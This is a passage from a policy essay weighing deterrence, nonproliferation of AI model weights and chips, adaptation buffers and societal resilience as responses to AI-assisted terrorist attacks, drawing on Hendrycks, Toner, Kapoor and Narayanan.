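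Deterrence is more promising against those who supply the means of attack. An AI company with customers, investors and a legal address has much to lose, as does a government that fears retaliation. Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI over the university shooting shows that the threat of prosecution is real, whatever the outcome. Deterrence is less effective against a foreign developer, or against an anonymous person who alters an open model and uploads the result.

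Individual terrorists, like organisations, prefer dependable weapons, but AI might make unfamiliar weapons more dependable. Aum Shinrikyo gave up on biological weapons after repeated failures. It might have kept trying if an expert had patiently diagnosed each failure, as AI might do for future groups.

### Whether dangerous models can stay out of reach

Because terrorists are less predictable than states, Hendrycks and colleagues propose limiting terrorists' capabilities instead of relying on deterrence. They call this nonproliferation, after the efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Companies would secure their models' weights and build safeguards into the models, and governments would keep track of advanced chips. Sellers would need a licence for each sale and have to report any later transfer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still at their recorded locations.

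Unlike uranium, chips can help to enforce the rules that govern them. A chip can estimate its position from the time signals take to reach it from known places. This estimate is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. Manufacturers could program chips to shut down if moved across a forbidden border, or to stop working without regular authorisation. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that such measures would reduce smuggling but not end it.

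Hendrycks and colleagues' best argument is that defenders may be unable to keep up. A virus can spread before anyone has developed a treatment, and many natural viruses still have no cure. Power grids and water systems often run old software for years because operators cannot interrupt the service to repair it. Defenders have to deal with every weakness because an attacker needs only one. Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread widely if it favours defence, but restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe.

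Toner accepts most of their reasoning. She agrees that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that a single success could be catastrophic. But she objects that nonproliferation aims at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Matching any given model quickly gets cheaper, even as building the world's best model gets more expensive. She writes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

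Toner asks readers to imagine that advances in nuclear technology kept reducing the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. If the IAEA's benchmark of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 had halved every year, it would have fallen to about 25 grams after ten years. In 2006, Georgian police caught a smuggler with less than 100 grams of highly enriched uranium, which would have been enough for a bomb under that lower benchmark. Eventually, anyone with enough land would come under suspicion, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. A nonproliferation system would become less effective every year even as it became more intrusive.

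This is a strong argument against relying on chip controls indefinitely, but a weaker one against a rule that bars developers from publishing the weights of models with a specified dangerous ability. Such a rule would help until another developer trained and released an equivalent model. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, expect control over which systems spread to become less feasible as the number of developers grows. A rule against publication would therefore need more and more countries to cooperate. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that rivals have cooperated before for their own safety, as when the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. But Russia knew where that material was stored, while governments may not know which developer will next publish a dangerous model.

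### How much the delay is worth

Toner proposes treating the time before a dangerous ability becomes widely available as an "adaptation buffer" in which society can prepare. The leading models show what attackers will soon be able to do. She suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring and helping the operators of essential services repair their systems. Better forecasts would let this work begin earlier. She also supports modest measures to delay the spread of dangerous abilities, including the current practice of keeping the most advanced models private.

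Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short. If AI improves very fast and several new threats arrive together, she does not "particularly like our chances". DNA screening is one of her examples, and the American policy will take full effect 26 months after the original deadline for issuing it, more than six times Epoch's average lag for open models. The buffer can be longer than the lag if the threat is visible early. When she wrote, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens. An open model may also need expensive hardware at first, which could keep some lone actors from running it for another year or two.

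Righetti's simulations allow a rough estimate of how much risk a delay would avoid. In them, the AI help he specifies raises the yearly chance that a lone actor starts an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent. Withholding that help for four months would avoid a third of one year's increase, or 0.3 percentage points in total. A defence that cut the higher risk by a third would avoid 0.35 points in every year it lasted. Keeping the help from attackers permanently would avoid the full 0.9 points every year. On these figures, permanent nonproliferation would be the better policy if it worked, but a short delay would avoid much less risk over time than even a modest lasting defence.

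### Whether society can build the defences

Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because weapons needed enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. Rivals can match the leading models within months. If a government relied mainly on AI nonproliferation, a single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat that policy and leave society unprepared.

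They also worry about what enforcement would require. Export controls on chips would not be enough, so governments would have to restrict open models and perhaps decide which models companies could offer. New technologies would prompt demands for similar controls, and temporary powers could become permanent. The burden would fall on developers and ordinary users as well as the few people who wanted to cause harm. Bostrom's proposal for mass surveillance raises the same worry in a more extreme form.

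Kapoor and Narayanan take much of their evidence from computing. The American government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, but encryption later became the basis of secure banking and shopping online. Programs that find software flaws faster than any person have been freely available for years. Defenders used them too, and often had better access than attackers to the systems being tested. People responded to the early computer worms by improving software and repairing it faster, without restricting who could use a computer.

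These examples support resilience against cyberattacks better than resilience against epidemics. Early worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down major websites, but society survived and learned from its mistakes. A first biological attack that killed millions would do far more harm before society could learn from it. A software company can send a fix to every customer in a day, whereas a vaccine takes much longer to develop, make and deliver. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack still requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can tighten control over them now, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

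Resilience in biology also depends partly on chokepoints. Screening DNA orders restricts a physical input, much as nuclear security does. Toner recommends it, as do Kapoor and Narayanan, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite it as a model for the safeguards that AI companies should adopt. The disagreement is mainly about whether governments should restrict the AI model or the materials an attacker would need.

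Resilience is politically difficult, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies and local institutions. The American government has a poor record of providing these, and schools, hospitals and small public bodies remain badly defended. Restrictions on a few AI companies are easier to impose, which makes them tempting even if they achieve less.

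The three camps differ most over whether a developer should publish the weights of a model that could guide a novice through an attack capable of killing millions. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep such weights from the public. Toner would welcome a delay but would not expect it to last. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that briefly restricting access can help defenders, but oppose licensing that would give governments lasting control over releases. If a model's main danger is hacking, a delay of a few months might be enough to repair the most important software. The case for withholding the weights is much stronger when a model could help start an epidemic, because the defences would take years to build and publication could not be reversed.
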